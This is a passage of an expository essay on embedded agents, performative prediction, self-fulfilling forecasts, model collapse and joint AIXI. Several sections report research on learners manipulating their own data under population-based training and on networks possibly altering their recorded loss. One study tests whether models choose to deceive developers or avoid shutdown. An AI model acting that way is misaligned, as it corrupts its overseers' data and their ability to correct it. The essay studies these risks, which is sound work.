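The proof factors the probability of the next pair $(x_t, y_t)$ given the past as the probability of $y_t$ given the past times the probability of $x_t$ given the past and $y_t$. The $y$ factors from all time steps define one channel, and the $x$ factors define another. In both channels, outputs never depend on later inputs, and every channel with this property has a transducer. The transducers may have to store the whole past, and the process need not be stationary. Factoring out $x_t$ first would give two different agents.

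Suppose two speakers take turns producing the symbols of the golden mean process. Each follows the same rule: say 1 if the other has just said 0, and toss a coin if the other has just said 1. Neither speaker needs any memory, yet together they produce a process with a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits, because the memory is in the symbol that passes between them. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that this can't happen in a chain without feedback, where the complexity of the whole never exceeds the combined complexity of its parts.

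### Two beliefs that stay separate

An observer outside the loop who sees both agents' outputs and wants to predict what comes next needs a belief about the hidden state of T, the hidden state of U and the last output of U, which T has yet to respond to. If these have $|R|$, $|S|$ and $|X|$ possible values respectively, a joint probability distribution over them has $|R||S||X| - 1$ free parameters, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

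Ehrlich and colleagues prove that the outsider can usually do with far fewer. If the beliefs about the two agents are independent at the start, they stay independent. Imagine reading all the letters that two strangers send each other. Each letter tells you something about its writer, and each writer is influenced by the letters that arrive. But you have read those letters too, so what remains uncertain about one writer tells you nothing further about the other. The outsider can keep one belief about T and another about U with its last output, which takes

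$$(|R| - 1) + (|S||X| - 1) = |R| + |S||X| - 2$$

numbers. With three states for each agent and three possible outputs for U, this is 10 numbers instead of 26.

The saving grows quickly with the number of agents. In a version of the game of telephone, $N$ agents in a circle each pass their output to the next. An agent and its last output together have nine possible states, so a full joint belief needs $9^N - 1$ numbers, while separate beliefs need $8N$. For five agents, that is 59,048 numbers against 40.

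The proof requires independence at the start. If the two strangers had been at the same party before the first letter, evidence about what one remembers would also be evidence about the other.

### Transformers trained on the loop

Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether transformers use these separate beliefs. They trained small four-layer networks to predict sequences of eight paired symbols from two interacting agents. One agent was based on Mess3, the three-state process whose beliefs form a fractal, and the other on a two-state process called fractal2. At each step, each agent's input selected which version of its process ran.

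They then fitted linear maps from the last layer's activations to the exact beliefs about each agent. By the end of training, the maps explained at least 99.2 per cent of the variation in the beliefs ($R^2 \geq 0.992$). With the agents' roles swapped, however, they already explained at least 83 per cent before training, presumably because a random network's activations preserve a good deal of information about eight symbols. Training made this already close fit more precise. Maps fitted to the beliefs from shuffled sequences explained almost nothing.

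The stronger evidence comes from editing the activations. Ehrlich and colleagues took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and wrote it into the part of the activations that represents that agent. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the network's unedited forecast and the exact Bayesian forecast for the altered belief. Partial edits moved the forecast part of the way, as Bayes' rule predicts. Because the edits were in the last layer and at the last position, they show that the network's forecast depends on these beliefs, but they don't show that the network uses them to compute its later beliefs.

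Editing failed for some processes. When one of the agents was based on the simple nonunifilar source, in which the current state and symbol don't always determine the next state, the edits closed between 69 and 90 per cent of the gap in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the edit widened the gap between the forecast and the target by 41 per cent. A modified edit that didn't disturb the other agent's belief closed 14 per cent of the original gap. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why these loops behave differently.

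In telephone games with three to five agents based on Mess3, capturing 95 per cent of the variation in the last layer's activations took the number of independent directions needed for separate beliefs, to within one. For five agents, full joint beliefs would have needed 124 directions, about eleven times as many.

### Hiding one side of the exchange

The saving depends on seeing both sides of the correspondence. If half of the letters go missing, you have to guess what each reply was answering. That guess depends on your beliefs about both writers, so those beliefs are no longer independent.

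Ehrlich and colleagues show that seeing less can make prediction more demanding. They built loops of two agents with five states each and computed the exact beliefs of three observers, one who sees both agents' outputs and two who each see only one agent's. In the loop they analysed most closely, eight directions captured 95 per cent of the variation in the first observer's beliefs, while 22 were needed for each of the other two.

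Transformers trained on the same data followed this pattern loosely. The networks that saw everything needed 16 directions on average, and those that saw one side needed 27 or 28. Across five random versions of the loop, the network that saw less needed more directions in all ten comparisons, though sometimes only two more. The difference did not appear consistently when the researchers counted the directions needed for 80 per cent of the variation.

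An embedded agent is more like the observer with missing letters. It sees its own exchange with its surroundings, but the surroundings may contain other agents whose messages to one another it never sees. It then can't use the compact form for those parts of the world, even if the world does consist of separate agents.

### Who draws the line?

Feedback universality makes the boundary between a learner and its world a matter of choice. If every joint process can be split into two agents, then being able to split a process is not evidence that it contains two agents. For example, the golden mean process can be split into two speakers, although it was introduced as a single source of symbols.

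In a system without feedback, one can test a proposed split. A real component's recorded outputs don't depend on its later inputs, so if they do, the split is ruled out. Ehrlich and colleagues say that no such test exists once there is feedback. They say that whether it makes sense to treat each cell in a body as an agent, as one would treat each person in a country, depends on how complex the resulting parts are. Their formulas are one way to score this complexity. For the two speakers, the joint belief and the separate beliefs both need one number, so the split doesn't reduce complexity.

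The score measures how modular a process is, so a split that makes the description much more compact needn't contain agents either. Two sets of traffic lights that respond to each other's signals could have many internal states and a compact description as two parts without being agents in any interesting sense.

Both papers also assume that the most important choice, which events count as an agent's actions, has already been made. Baltieri and colleagues start with a fixed set of actions and a fixed set of observations. Ehrlich and colleagues start with a record already divided into two sequences, and their theorem shows how to interpret those sequences as agents. Emmy doesn't come with actions and observations already defined, so someone has to make that choice before either theory applies. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that their framework raises but does not settle the question of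 where one agent ends and another begins.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Another line of work makes the observer's choices explicit. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) revisit Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A thermostat is a regulator in this sense. Virgo and colleagues instead prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment.

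Their agents and environments are deterministic, and the beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. The observer chooses a good set $G$, which contains the combinations of agent state $x$ and environment state $y$ that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ contains a nonempty set $R$ that the coupled system never leaves once it is inside. The observer then attributes to the agent, in state $x$, the belief that the environment is in one of the states

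$$\psi(x) = \{y : (x,y) \in R\}.$$

These beliefs change consistently. If the observer starts from $\psi(x)$ and uses the agent's action and sensor reading to work out which states the environment could now be in, the belief attributed to the agent's next state includes all of them. The new belief may also include states that the evidence rules out, so the agent can forget something, but it never wrongly rules a state out.

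Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, a thermostat turns the heater on if the room is at 20 degrees or below and off if it is at 21 or above. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, it warms to 20 and then alternates between 20 and 21 forever. An observer could choose an $R$ that allows 19 or 20 degrees when the heater is on and 21 or 22 when it is off. The thermostat then "believes", while heating, that the room is at 19 or 20. After a step of heating, the room must be at 20 or 21, and a reading of 20 or below leaves only 20, which the belief still includes. Another observer could leave out 19 and 22 and interpret the thermostat as certain of the temperature at every step. Both interpretations are consistent.

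The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective's beliefs, which change with each clue. They emphasize that the observer chooses which system to treat as an agent, where its boundary lies, what it is trying to do and how it does it. The system's dynamics limit which interpretations are consistent, but don't determine a single one.

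In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) reach a similar conclusion for systems that behave randomly. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. The paper describes a system by its policy and an attributed state of mind by an imaginary environment with a success signal. The attribution is permissible if the policy maximises the probability of success in that environment.

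Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because any policy is optimal in an environment where success comes whatever the system does. For a deterministic system, there is also an environment in which its policy is the only optimal one. For the controller with the hidden bit, this could be a world in which a third hold in a row, or any other departure from its routine, makes success impossible forever. The controller behaves exactly as if it believed it was in that world. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever be useful, but it shows that behaviour alone can't separate agents from everything else. They suspect that ranking attributions will require taking account of the limits on an agent's memory and computation.

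Attributed beliefs update by Bayes' rule, but as though the agent had also learned that it has not yet succeeded, even if it cannot know this. The goal is to succeed at least once, so the agent's next action makes no difference in worlds where it has already succeeded, and only the other worlds should affect its choice. An observer predicting the agent's surroundings would not make this adjustment, so the beliefs that best explain an agent's actions can differ from the most accurate beliefs about its world.

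### Can the agent hold the joint model?

In all of this work, the modeller stands outside what it models. The transformers that Ehrlich and colleagues trained take the agents' exchanges as input, but the agents don't receive the transformers' forecasts. Virgo and colleagues attribute to a regulator beliefs about its environment, but no forecast of its own behaviour. Baltieri and colleagues suggest looking for beliefs that trained AI systems have about themselves, but leave this to future work. Their joint model describes an exchange without specifying who holds the description.

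The controller has three states, too few to hold the joint model, which needs five. After a reset, the controller moves to the first-hold mode whatever the reading was, so its memory is the same whether the next reading will be 1 with probability 0.82 or 0.18.

A larger controller, with five memory states, could follow the same routine while also keeping track of the current joint state. Its actions would be the same, so the joint process would be the same and its model would be correct. It would have a self-model, because the joint state predicts the controller's next action as well as the next reading. The model wouldn't have to contain itself, because it covers only the actions and readings that pass between the controller and the environment, not the memory that stores it. But the controller would need to get the model's probabilities from somewhere. An outsider who saw only its actions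 and observations couldn't tell it from the original controller, because the extra memory doesn't affect its actions. The agent model for both has three states.

The difficulty begins when the controller uses the model to decide what to do. Suppose that after two readings of 1, its model forecasts another 1 with probability 0.89, so it decides a second hold isn't worth making and resets immediately. The situation in the fourth row of the table then never occurs, and the joint process has four states instead of five. A controller that started with the four-state model would predict its own behaviour correctly. But that model lacks the forecast for the second hold that led the controller to skip it.

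## What happens when a forecast changes what it forecasts?

A controller that skips a measurement because of its own forecast changes the process it is forecasting. A forecaster who controls nothing can have the same effect if other people hear the forecast and act on it.

Suppose a radio presenter announces each morning the probability $p$ that the town's petrol station will run dry that day. Drivers who hear a high figure fill up early, so the station runs dry with probability $0.2 + 0.5p$. The presenter doesn't know this rule. She makes the same announcement for several months, counts how often the station ran dry, switches to announcing that frequency, and repeats the process. If she starts with 0, the station runs dry on 20 per cent of days, so she switches to 0.2, and it then runs dry on 30 per cent of days. Her announcements go 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on, and each step halves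 the distance to 0.4. This is a fixed point, an announcement that is correct once people have reacted to it.

It is not the announcement with the lowest loss. Her average log loss is the entropy of the event plus a penalty for the gap between the announced and actual probabilities.

| Announced | Actual | Entropy (bits) | Cost of the gap (bits) | Loss (bits, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175 | 0.288 | 0.865 | 0.055 | 0.921 |
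| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.881 | 0.041 | 0.922 |
| 0.3 | 0.350 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.942 |
| 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.954 | 0.002 | 0.956 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 |

The loss is lowest when the announced probability is near 0.175. The station then runs dry on about 29 per cent of days, so the announcement is 11 percentage points too low, but it calms drivers and makes the days easier to predict. If the forecast didn't change the source, the correct figure would have the lowest loss.

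The same thing happens in nearly every case where the forecast influences the outcome. If the presenter moves from 0.4 to 0.39, the gap between her forecast and the event's probability adds less than 0.0001 bits to her expected loss. The lower forecast also makes the event slightly more predictable, which lowers her expected loss by 0.003 bits, about forty times as much. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that for smooth responses drawn at random from a broad class, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point.

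The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. With squared error instead of log loss, the presenter's average loss is $0.2 + 0.1p$, so her best announcement is 0, although the station then runs dry on one day in five on average. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is bounded, one can design a scoring rule whose best forecast is as close to a fixed point as one likes. They also show that no rule can do this in general for events with three or more outcomes.

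There may be no fixed point. Suppose the owner orders an extra delivery whenever the announced probability is one half or more, and the station runs dry on every day without one. If the presenter announces 0, she sees the station run dry every day and switches to 1. It then never runs dry, so she switches back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Her lowest possible loss is 1 bit, from announcing exactly 0.5, but that forecast is still wrong because the station never runs dry. It would be correct if the owner tossed a coin on hearing exactly 0.5 to decide whether to order. Reflective oracles use a similar randomization.

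### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this to machine learning in general. A deployed model with parameter $w'$ produces data with law $q_{w'}$, because people respond to it. The average loss of another model $w$ on those data is

$$\mathrm{DPR}(w', w) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_{w'}}\,\ell(z; w),$$

which they call the decoupled performative risk. The performative risk, $\mathrm{PR}(w) = \mathrm{DPR}(w,w)$, is the loss a model incurs on the data it causes. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that it causes, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. The presenter's stable announcement is 0.4, and her optimal one is about 0.175 under log loss.

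Retraining means fitting a new model to the data that the previous one caused. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model under conditions on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the law of the data moves when the parameter moves by one unit. The convexity constant $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, and the smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the parameter or the data. Retraining converges if

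$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

and each round shrinks the distance to the stable model by a factor of at least $\gamma/(\varepsilon\beta)$. For the presenter with squared error, $\gamma$ equals $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the distance halves each time.

None of these conditions can be dropped. For example, take the loss $zw$, with $w$ between −1 and 1, and let the data be $z = 0.01w'$, where $w'$ is the deployed value of $w$. The data respond only weakly to $w'$, but the loss has no curvature in $w$. If $w'$ is slightly positive, the loss is smallest at $w = -1$. Once −1 is deployed, the loss is smallest at $w = 1$, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still presents the 2020 theorem as the basic guarantee for retraining.

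A neural network's loss generally isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead lets the data distribution depend on the network's predictions, which removes the need for convexity in the weights. Retraining on older data can also help. If the station ran dry with probability $1-p$, a presenter who started at 0.2 and fitted each announcement to the latest period alone would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. If she fitted her next announcement to both periods together, she would get 0.5, which is the fixed point. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that retraining on data from earlier deployments converges for a broader class of problems.

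Whether a stable point exists is an older question. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the public's response is continuous, some public forecast will be correct. A 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, describes the retraining theorem as an algorithmic counterpart of their result. It adds that retraining can converge even when the problem is not realizable, which matters for a learner smaller than its world.

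Retraining can converge to a bad forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When the response is strong, this bound can be too wide to rule out any model. Suppose the station runs dry with probability $0.1 + 0.8p$ when the forecast is $p$. Retraining converges to 0.5, the worst possible forecast, which has an average squared error of 0.25. Forecasting 0 or 1 reduces the average to 0.1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can converge to the worst model whenever $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, a range in which it is guaranteed to converge.

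### When training selects for steering

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, wrote a short story about these problems in 2019, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A company builds a machine that learns to predict anything people ask about. An intern worries that several different predictions might each come true if announced, and that the machine must somehow choose between them. A mathematician replies that the learning algorithm only moves each output towards what it should have been, so it doesn't choose a self-fulfilling prediction and may never reach one. An economist compares the strategies inside the machine to traders in a prediction market, who can profit by betting on surprising events and then causing them. Demski did not intend any of the characters to be entirely right.

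In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues' paper, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The published probability equals the resulting probability of a run at three fixed points, 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Retraining that starts below 60 per cent settles at 10, and retraining that starts above it settles at 90, so the outcome depends on the starting forecast. The log loss is the same at 10 and 90 per cent, because it depends only on how predictable the run is. A forecaster that minimized log loss over all possible announcements would announce about 97 per cent, and the bank would then suffer a run about 94 per cent of the time.

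Whether training leads to such a forecaster depends on whether the training procedure credits an answer for its effects on later questions. In *Partial Agency*, an essay he describes as very rough intuitions, Demski imagines a network that could answer one question slightly worse to make a later question much easier. In supervised learning, where each answer is scored against a known target, the gradient from the earlier question penalizes this manipulation. The gradient from the later question rewards whatever produced the good later answer, but does not specially reward the manipulation that made the question easy. Parts of the network that benefit from the easy question without taking part in the manipulation therefore grow at the expense of the part that carries it out. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, credits actions with later rewards.

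Demski offers this as a tendency and asks whether anyone can formalize it. The same part of a network might happen to produce both the manipulation and the later answer, and would then receive credit for both. He also warns that the argument doesn't rule out a network that has learned to pursue its own goals. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai adds that such a network could try to alter the recorded loss for the current question, without planning across several questions.

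Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested how the choice of algorithm affects a learner's behaviour. In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and the intended answer is to predict zero for both. If its prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the noise in the first number disappears on the next step. Raising that prediction from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error, but if the noise has a variance of 1, it reduces the error on the next step by 1.

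Ordinary stochastic gradient descent learned the intended answer. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often predicted the second number less accurately in order to remove the noise from the first. The loss was the same, but population-based training compared learners after their predictions had affected the data.

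In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now and a full point less on the next turn. The designers wanted the agent to consider only the current reward, and so always defect. Simple policy-gradient agents did, but agents under population-based training often cooperated. Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, although it was set to ignore later rewards and had no outer procedure such as population-based training. Q-learning mostly updates its value for cooperating during streaks of cooperation, when the reward is 0, and its value for defecting during streaks of defection, when the reward is −1/2. This correlation between successive actions made the two values look about equal.

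Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any manipulation. This nearly removed the effect in both tests, but it failed in a simulated news recommender. In that simulation, showing an article raised users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article tended to leave. User interests drifted under any training method, but they drifted further with population-based training. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent, so testing weak learners may not reveal the problem.

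The petrol station example shows the same difference. Suppose a network has radio presenters in 100 towns that all follow the first rule, and each presenter announces a slightly different figure. If every presenter refits to the local frequency, they all move to 0.4. If the network instead replaces the worst-scoring presenters with imitators of the best, who vary the figure slightly at random, the announcements drift towards 0.175. Nobody in the network needs to understand drivers or intend to influence them. Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a forecasting product on the public and keep the one with the lowest error.

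A predictor can make a self-fulfilling prediction without recognizing itself. John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) responds to the Predict-O-Matic parable by arguing that a predictor might model the world without identifying any part of it as itself. His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, points out that such a predictor might still believe that extremely accurate predictors exist, and that this belief could lead it to make predictions that come true because someone made them.

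### Which surface does the learning coefficient describe?

Singular learning theory derives the learning coefficient from the shape of the loss around its minimum. When the source depends on the parameter, each deployed model has its own decoupled loss surface, computed with the data distribution fixed at the one that model produces. The performative risk has another surface, for which the distribution changes with the parameter. These surfaces can have different learning coefficients.

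Suppose the station runs dry with probability $\tfrac12 + a(p - \tfrac12)$, where $a$ is the strength of the public's response, and score the forecast by squared error. This corresponds to a model that treats each outcome as a draw from a bell curve of fixed width centred on $p$. The stable announcement is 1/2. On data from that announcement, the excess loss of any other figure is $(p-\tfrac12)^2$, so the decoupled surface has a learning coefficient of 1/2. The performative risk is

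$$\mathrm{PR}(p) = \tfrac14 + (1-2a)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

| Strength of response $a$ | Coefficient of the decoupled surface | Best announcements, counting the response | Coefficient of the performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | all equally good | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the loss is lowest at the ends of the range and rises from there in a straight line instead of a curve.

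A Bayesian learner that keeps one model deployed while it collects data is learning from a fixed source, so Watanabe's theory applies, with the coefficient of the decoupled surface for that model. Each redeployment starts a new problem with a new surface. If the learner updates continuously, the samples are neither independent nor identically distributed, but one simple case can still be worked out exactly. Suppose the presenter of the original example starts with all probabilities equally likely, updates every evening and announces her new average. After $n$ days, $k$ of them dry, she announces $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which converges to 0.4. Using natural logarithms, her free energy is

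$$F_n = n\,H(k/n) + \tfrac12\log n + \text{a bounded remainder},$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The coefficient 1/2 is that of the decoupled surface at 0.4. This formula holds for any sequence of outcomes whose frequency stays away from 0 and 1, whatever caused them. But the first term is no longer the loss of the best approximation to a fixed truth, because $k/n$ depends on what she announced along the way. No one has proved a similar result for neural networks with singular surfaces.

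This learner's free energy contains no term for the advantage of announcing 0.175, because Bayes' rule weighs parameters by how well they predicted the outcomes that occurred, not by the outcomes they would have caused. Elliott and colleagues' importance weights leave out the same effect in Newcomb's problem. Lau and colleagues' method also measures a decoupled surface if it evaluates nearby weights on stored data instead of deploying them.

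If people respond only to a network's predictions, two weight settings that give identical predictions also cause identical data, so they tie on every surface. The product model from earlier would keep its cross of equally good weights. If someone could inspect the weights and respond to them directly, those ties could break. The learning coefficient depends on how the tied weights are arranged, so it could then change even if every prediction stayed the same.

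### A frozen forecaster and a retrained one

In computational mechanics, the petrol station's response is a channel from announcements to outcomes. This channel has only one causal state, because yesterday's announcement doesn't affect today's outcome. If the presenter never changes her announcement, the joint process also has one state, and its statistical complexity is zero.

Retraining gives a series of such processes. As the announcements go from 0 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and on towards 0.4, the entropy rate rises from 0.722 to 0.881, 0.934, 0.954 and on towards 0.971 bits per day, so the days become less predictable each time she corrects her forecast. Computational mechanics describes every process in the series exactly, but it doesn't determine which one a forecaster should prefer. Statistical complexity can't rank them because it is zero for all of them. Ranking them by entropy rate would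 favour announcing 0, which makes the days most predictable but is a badly wrong forecast.

A fixed rule for producing announcements can still produce announcements that change. Suppose the presenter always announces yesterday's outcome as certain, and the owner orders extra fuel whenever the announced probability of running dry is at least one half. Every announcement is then wrong, and the station alternates between running dry and staying open. An outsider who sees the record needs an epsilon-machine with two causal states, or one bit of memory, to predict it perfectly. But if the presenter announced that machine's forecasts, the owner would respond to them and make them wrong too. The machine is therefore an optimal predictor only when the owner doesn't hear its forecasts.

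A language model's output can affect its later output with or without retraining. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a model with fixed weights that repeatedly receives its own output as input. Because the weights, the instructions and the method of choosing words stay the same, each step applies the same random rule to the previous text, and computational mechanics can describe this kind of system. The paper contrasts it with retraining, which changes the rule, and notes that the variety of sentences can increase in such chains. Retrieval can also create feedback without retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a model's responses become less varied when it retrieves documents it wrote itself.

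### Models that learn from their own output

Training a model on text written by its predecessor is an extreme case of performative prediction. If the predecessor's distribution is $p$, its text also has distribution $p$, so the response is $f(p) = p$ and every distribution is a fixed point. Retraining therefore doesn't correct drift away from the original data, and errors accumulate.

*RAG Collapse* illustrates this with a fair die that is rolled ten times and then reweighted to match the results. If no 2 came up, the new die can never roll a 2. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73 per cent of the time. After enough rounds of rolling and reweighting, only one face is left. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the corresponding effect, now called model collapse, in several kinds of model, including language models. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarizes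 their result as a drift away from the true distribution, after which rare events disappear for good.

The outcome depends on what happens to the original data. If a fifth of every new data set is fresh text by people, the response becomes $f(p) = 0.2r + 0.8p$, where $r$ is the frequency in human text. The only fixed point is then $r$, and apart from sampling noise, the gap between $p$ and $r$ shrinks by a fifth each generation. Keeping the old data also helps. In the die example, if each new set of ten rolls is added to all the previous ones, the average squared error in the weights never exceeds about 1.6 times that of a die fitted to the first ten rolls. If each set replaces the last, the error reaches nearly nine times that of the first die by the twentieth generation. *Technohybridism* (2026) reports the same contrast from a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that model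 output caused no collapse when it accumulated alongside real data.

Besides the effects of chance, a model can also have a systematic bias. Suppose each generation uses a rare word 10 per cent less often than it appears in the training data. If each generation's output replaces the data, the word's frequency falls to less than 0.003 per cent of its original level after 100 generations. If the output is added to the data instead, the word is still about two thirds as common as it was, though still declining. Text on the internet accumulates more than it gets replaced, so this slower decline is probably more realistic. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* also cites 2025 work that found that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions.

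People also choose which outputs to keep. According to the summary in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, if people use a reward model (a model that scores outputs by estimated human preference) to choose texts for the next data set, retraining gradually optimizes for that score. This is a kind of selection for steering, since the chosen texts determine the next source. *Technohybridism* adds a loop that doesn't need retraining, in which people adopt phrases from AI systems and pass them on to others, whose writing may end up in a later model's data.

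### Text about AI that changes how AI behaves

Text about AI systems can act as a forecast of how they will behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes language models behave as it describes. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the initial training data. For the third and fourth, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the data. The third model's documents described AI systems that behave badly in high-stakes situations, and the fourth's described systems that behave well.

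They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios and asked it to choose, as an AI assistant, between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
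| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The strongest result is for the documents about well-behaved AI, which also lowered the rate in scenarios they didn't cover. The evidence that bad forecasts cause bad behaviour is more mixed. Removing text about AI helped in both sets, but adding documents about misbehaving AI made no difference in the textbook scenarios.

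All four models then went through the same post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose misaligned actions in 9 per cent of article scenarios, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what a self-fulfilling prophecy would produce. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. The misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2 per cent with the late addition and 13.2 per cent with the documents added throughout. With either timing, the average score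 on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. Their models are also far smaller than the leading ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than a real task. The researchers describe the test as measuring how the model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave. In deployment, a model playing an AI assistant behaves as it predicts an assistant would, so the text that shapes the prediction also shapes the behaviour.

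These documents mention AI systems but don't depend on the models trained on them. The models would start to influence the data if reports of their behavior were used to train later models.

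## Can a learner include itself among its hypotheses?

When a learner's outputs change its data, it has no fixed source to learn from. A Bayesian learner might recover a fixed source by making each hypothesis describe a whole world, including the learner itself. If one of these hypotheses were true, the problem would be realizable and the usual guarantees would apply. The obstacles are size, computability and contradiction.

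### Size, computability and contradiction

A world that contains a learner does all of the learner's computing and more. This is why the time-limited version of Solomonoff induction gave zero probability to every world that could run it. The obstacle is the time and memory needed to run such a world, not the length of its description. A short program can describe a huge world with a learner in it, and the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain its own source code. The world's size would therefore not be an obstacle for a learner with unlimited time and memory.

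Computability would still be an obstacle. For any program that forecasts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run it and print whichever bit was assigned the lower probability. The forecaster never gives more than an even chance to the bit that appears, so no program can predict every computable sequence well. Solomonoff's ideal predictor can, but only because it is uncomputable. A program can approximate its forecasts better and better, but no program can compute how close the approximations are. Because the ideal predictor is uncomputable, any world that contains it is too, so that world is not among the predictor's hypotheses.

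One could try to include such worlds by giving the hypotheses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains why an ordinary oracle isn't enough. The ideal predictor for programs with that oracle needs a stronger oracle. If the programs get the stronger one, their ideal predictor needs an even stronger one.

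Contradiction is an obstacle when the world responds to the forecast. The petrol station owner who ordered extra fuel whenever he heard a probability of one half or more made every forecast wrong. More computing power wouldn't have helped, because there was no correct forecast to compute. Contradiction also causes the computability problem. The program that prints whichever bit the ideal predictor gives the lower probability can't make that predictor fail, because the program can't run it. If the world and the predictor had equal computing power, the program could run the predictor, and the contradiction would return.

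### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

The most direct way to put AIXI among its own hypotheses is to have it predict its actions the same way it predicts its percepts (each an observation and a reward). Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. They note that people usually assumed it would fail but had not proved it.

Standard AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as given and assign probabilities only to percepts. Joint AIXI's hypotheses assign probabilities to the whole history of actions and percepts, as Solomonoff induction does with any other sequence. To evaluate an action $a$ after a history $h$, joint AIXI first updates as though it had already taken the action. If hypothesis $\nu_i$ has prior weight $w_i$, its new weight is

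$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}.$$

The agent's own action is therefore evidence about the world. Suppose joint AIXI drives a car and has two equally likely hypotheses. In one, the road is icy and the car brakes with probability 0.9. In the other, the road is dry and the car brakes with probability 0.1. The agent puts the probability of ice at 90 per cent when it considers braking and at 10 per cent when it considers driving on, so driving on looks much safer than it is. Standard AIXI would put it at 50 per cent in both cases.

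An agent following evidential decision theory judges an action by what it would learn from taking it, whereas one following causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. In this example, the two theories would agree if the agent had already seen whether the road was icy.

Joint AIXI and standard AIXI also agree if the prior treats the agent and the environment as independent, so that each pair's weight is the product of two separate weights. Actions then give no evidence about the environment, and joint AIXI's model of the environment matches standard AIXI's up to a constant factor. Wyeth and Hutter also describe an intermediate mixture, which uses the joint hypotheses' forecasts but reweights each hypothesis only by how well it predicted the percepts, given the actions. Its total log loss on percepts exceeds that of either joint AIXI or standard AIXI by at most a constant.

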